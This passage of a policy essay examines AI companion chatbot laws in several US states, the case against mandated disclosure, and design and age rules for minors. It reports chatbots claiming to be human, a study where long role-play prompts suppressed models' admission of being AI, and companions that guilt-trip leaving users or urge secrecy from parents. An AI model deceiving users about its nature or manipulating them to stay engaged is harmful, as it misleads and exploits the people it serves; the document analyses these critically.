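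A duty to disclose also makes deception easier to prove. Under California's 2019 law, a prosecutor must prove that the bot's owner meant to mislead someone and wanted a sale or a vote. In Washington, a transcript in which a companion chatbot claims to be human would be strong evidence by itself, although operators could still argue that they had taken reasonable measures. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* notes that private individuals can sue there. California also allows private suits over companion chatbots, but only by people who suffered an actual injury. Someone who always knew that the companion was AI would struggle to show that a missing notice had harmed them.

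Preventing a chatbot from lying about being AI is harder than adding a banner. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested whether models disclose that they are AI when asked, and how the deploying company's instructions affect this. Longer instructions, of about 200 words, made models less likely to disclose it. The effect was greatest in role play, where a long character description was enough to suppress disclosure even if it didn't mention how to answer such questions. Companion services depend on detailed characters, so they are especially exposed to this problem.

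The researchers then added the instruction "Always disclose you are AI when asked." With models from Hume, a voice AI company, this consistently improved answers to typed questions but hardly changed answers to spoken ones. A company relying on such an instruction could therefore comply in its text app but not on the telephone, where people may be easier to fool.

A strict ban on claiming to be human also affects people who want the fiction. On Character.AI, a user writing a detective story might have a character ask the detective, played by the AI, whether he is human. Washington's rule has no exception for role play and forbids any output that conflicts with the notice. Courts may decide that a line in a story does not conflict with it, or companies may make their characters step out of the story to be safe, which would interrupt a fiction that adult users had knowingly chosen.

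### The general case against mandated disclosure

The best-known criticism of disclosure rules is *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), by the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider. They looked at mortgages, medical consent, privacy policies and many other fields, and argued that mandated disclosure regularly fails. For a disclosure to work, lawmakers must choose the right information, companies must present it clearly, and people must notice it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. A failure at any of these steps can make the disclosure ineffective.

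They also argue that each notice makes the others less useful, because people receive far more disclosures than they could ever read. Lawmakers keep adding notices anyway, since a notice looks cheap and provokes little opposition. A disclosure rule can be worse than nothing if it is adopted instead of a rule that would have helped, or if it lets a company cite the notice when a customer complains.

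An identity notice avoids some of these problems. It is one short sentence, and people can use it without specialist knowledge. Someone who gets an unexpected call can hang up, as more than half of the lender's customers did. But a notice at the start of every chat adds to the many disclosures people already see, and the security-warning experiments suggest that people will stop noticing it if it always looks the same. For users who already know they are talking to an AI, it also fails Ben-Shahar and Schneider's last condition, because it gives them no new reason to decide anything differently.

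California's record on their argument that disclosure replaces stronger regulation is mixed. According to the State Assembly's analysis, SB 243 once included a rule against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, a technique that encourages people to keep coming back. The enacted version lacks it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes SB 243 as the most limited and disclosure-focused of the California, Oregon and Washington laws. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) adds that it lacked the other two states' stronger bans on manipulative ways of keeping users engaged. However, a year after passing SB 243, California passed Adam's Law, which contains many such limits for children. Requiring disclosure evidently did not stop the legislature from regulating further, though the second law does little for adults.

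Complying with SB 243 does not relieve an operator of obligations under any other law, so a company cannot defeat a negligence claim just by showing that it displayed the notice. The company could still argue to a jury that the user knew the companion was an AI.

### Better moments, safer designs and rules for children

Lawmakers could require notices at the moments when they matter instead of at fixed intervals. All twelve state laws already do something similar by requiring operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Tobey and colleagues explain that Oregon also requires operators to use clinical best practices to plan additional help for users who continue to express such thoughts after a referral. Someone having suicidal thoughts needs a way to reach a human more than a reminder that the chatbot isn't human.

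A companion could identify itself at less sensitive moments, such as when a user asks, before it recommends a purchase, or when it gives medical or legal advice. A notice could also state the chatbot's aim, though none of the companion laws compared here requires that. The notice that revealed a campaign chatbot's intent cut its persuasive effect roughly in half. Notices triggered by signs of dependence, as in China's draft, are harder to justify because the provider would have to monitor users' emotional state and would then remind exactly the people whom Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect reminders to hurt.

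Rules about design protect people whether or not they read a disclosure. Washington will require operators to take reasonable measures to prevent companions from simulating loneliness or guilt when a minor tries to leave, soliciting purchases to keep the relationship going, or encouraging secrecy from parents. The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives some support to regulating design, because all participants knew they were talking to AI and the warmer versions still caused more distress at separation. The warmer versions did not measurably worsen mental health, so the trial does not justify a ban on warmth. A ban on guilt-tripping users who want to leave needs less evidence, because they would lose nothing of value.

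Vague design rules create their own problems. A New York law that takes effect in January 2027 bars operators from providing twelve chatbot features to minors. These include suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or able to feel human emotions; drawing on personal information that a user gave more than twelve hours earlier; and "flattery or sycophancy". Each violation can cost up to $25,000. *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that an earlier draft banned only flattery that took priority over the user's safety. The enacted version drops that condition and does not define flattery, so it is unclear whether a chatbot may tell a teenager that she asked a smart question.

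Adam's Law gives children the most detailed protection. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can chat for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day, receives no push notifications, and uses a chatbot that keeps no memories between conversations. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be sentient, conscious, capable of emotion or human. This rule covers much more than an ordinary identity notice does, including the inner qualities that people in Rubin and colleagues' studies seemed to doubt when a machine expressed concern. OpenAI supported the law (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

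Limits on time and memory don't depend on persuading a teenager, so they address heavy use more directly than a reminder does. Their benefits are also uncertain, because nobody has tested these particular limits in a trial and a child could move to a service that ignores the law. Still, many children could be affected. Popular AI cites a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month.

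Rules for children also affect adults, because companies have to know which users are children. California lets operators either determine users' ages or apply the child protections to everyone. New York allows the twelve restricted features only for users whom the operator has established to be adults, and a user's own statement about their age counts only if they say they are a minor. Operators must offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that does not require government identification or that lets the user remain anonymous to the operator. The Business Council of New York State opposed an earlier draft in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, objecting that it amounted to age checks for all users and that poorer students could lose AI tutors if companies withdrew them. Adults who like a companion because they don't have to explain themselves to it may have to prove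 their age before it can remember past conversations.
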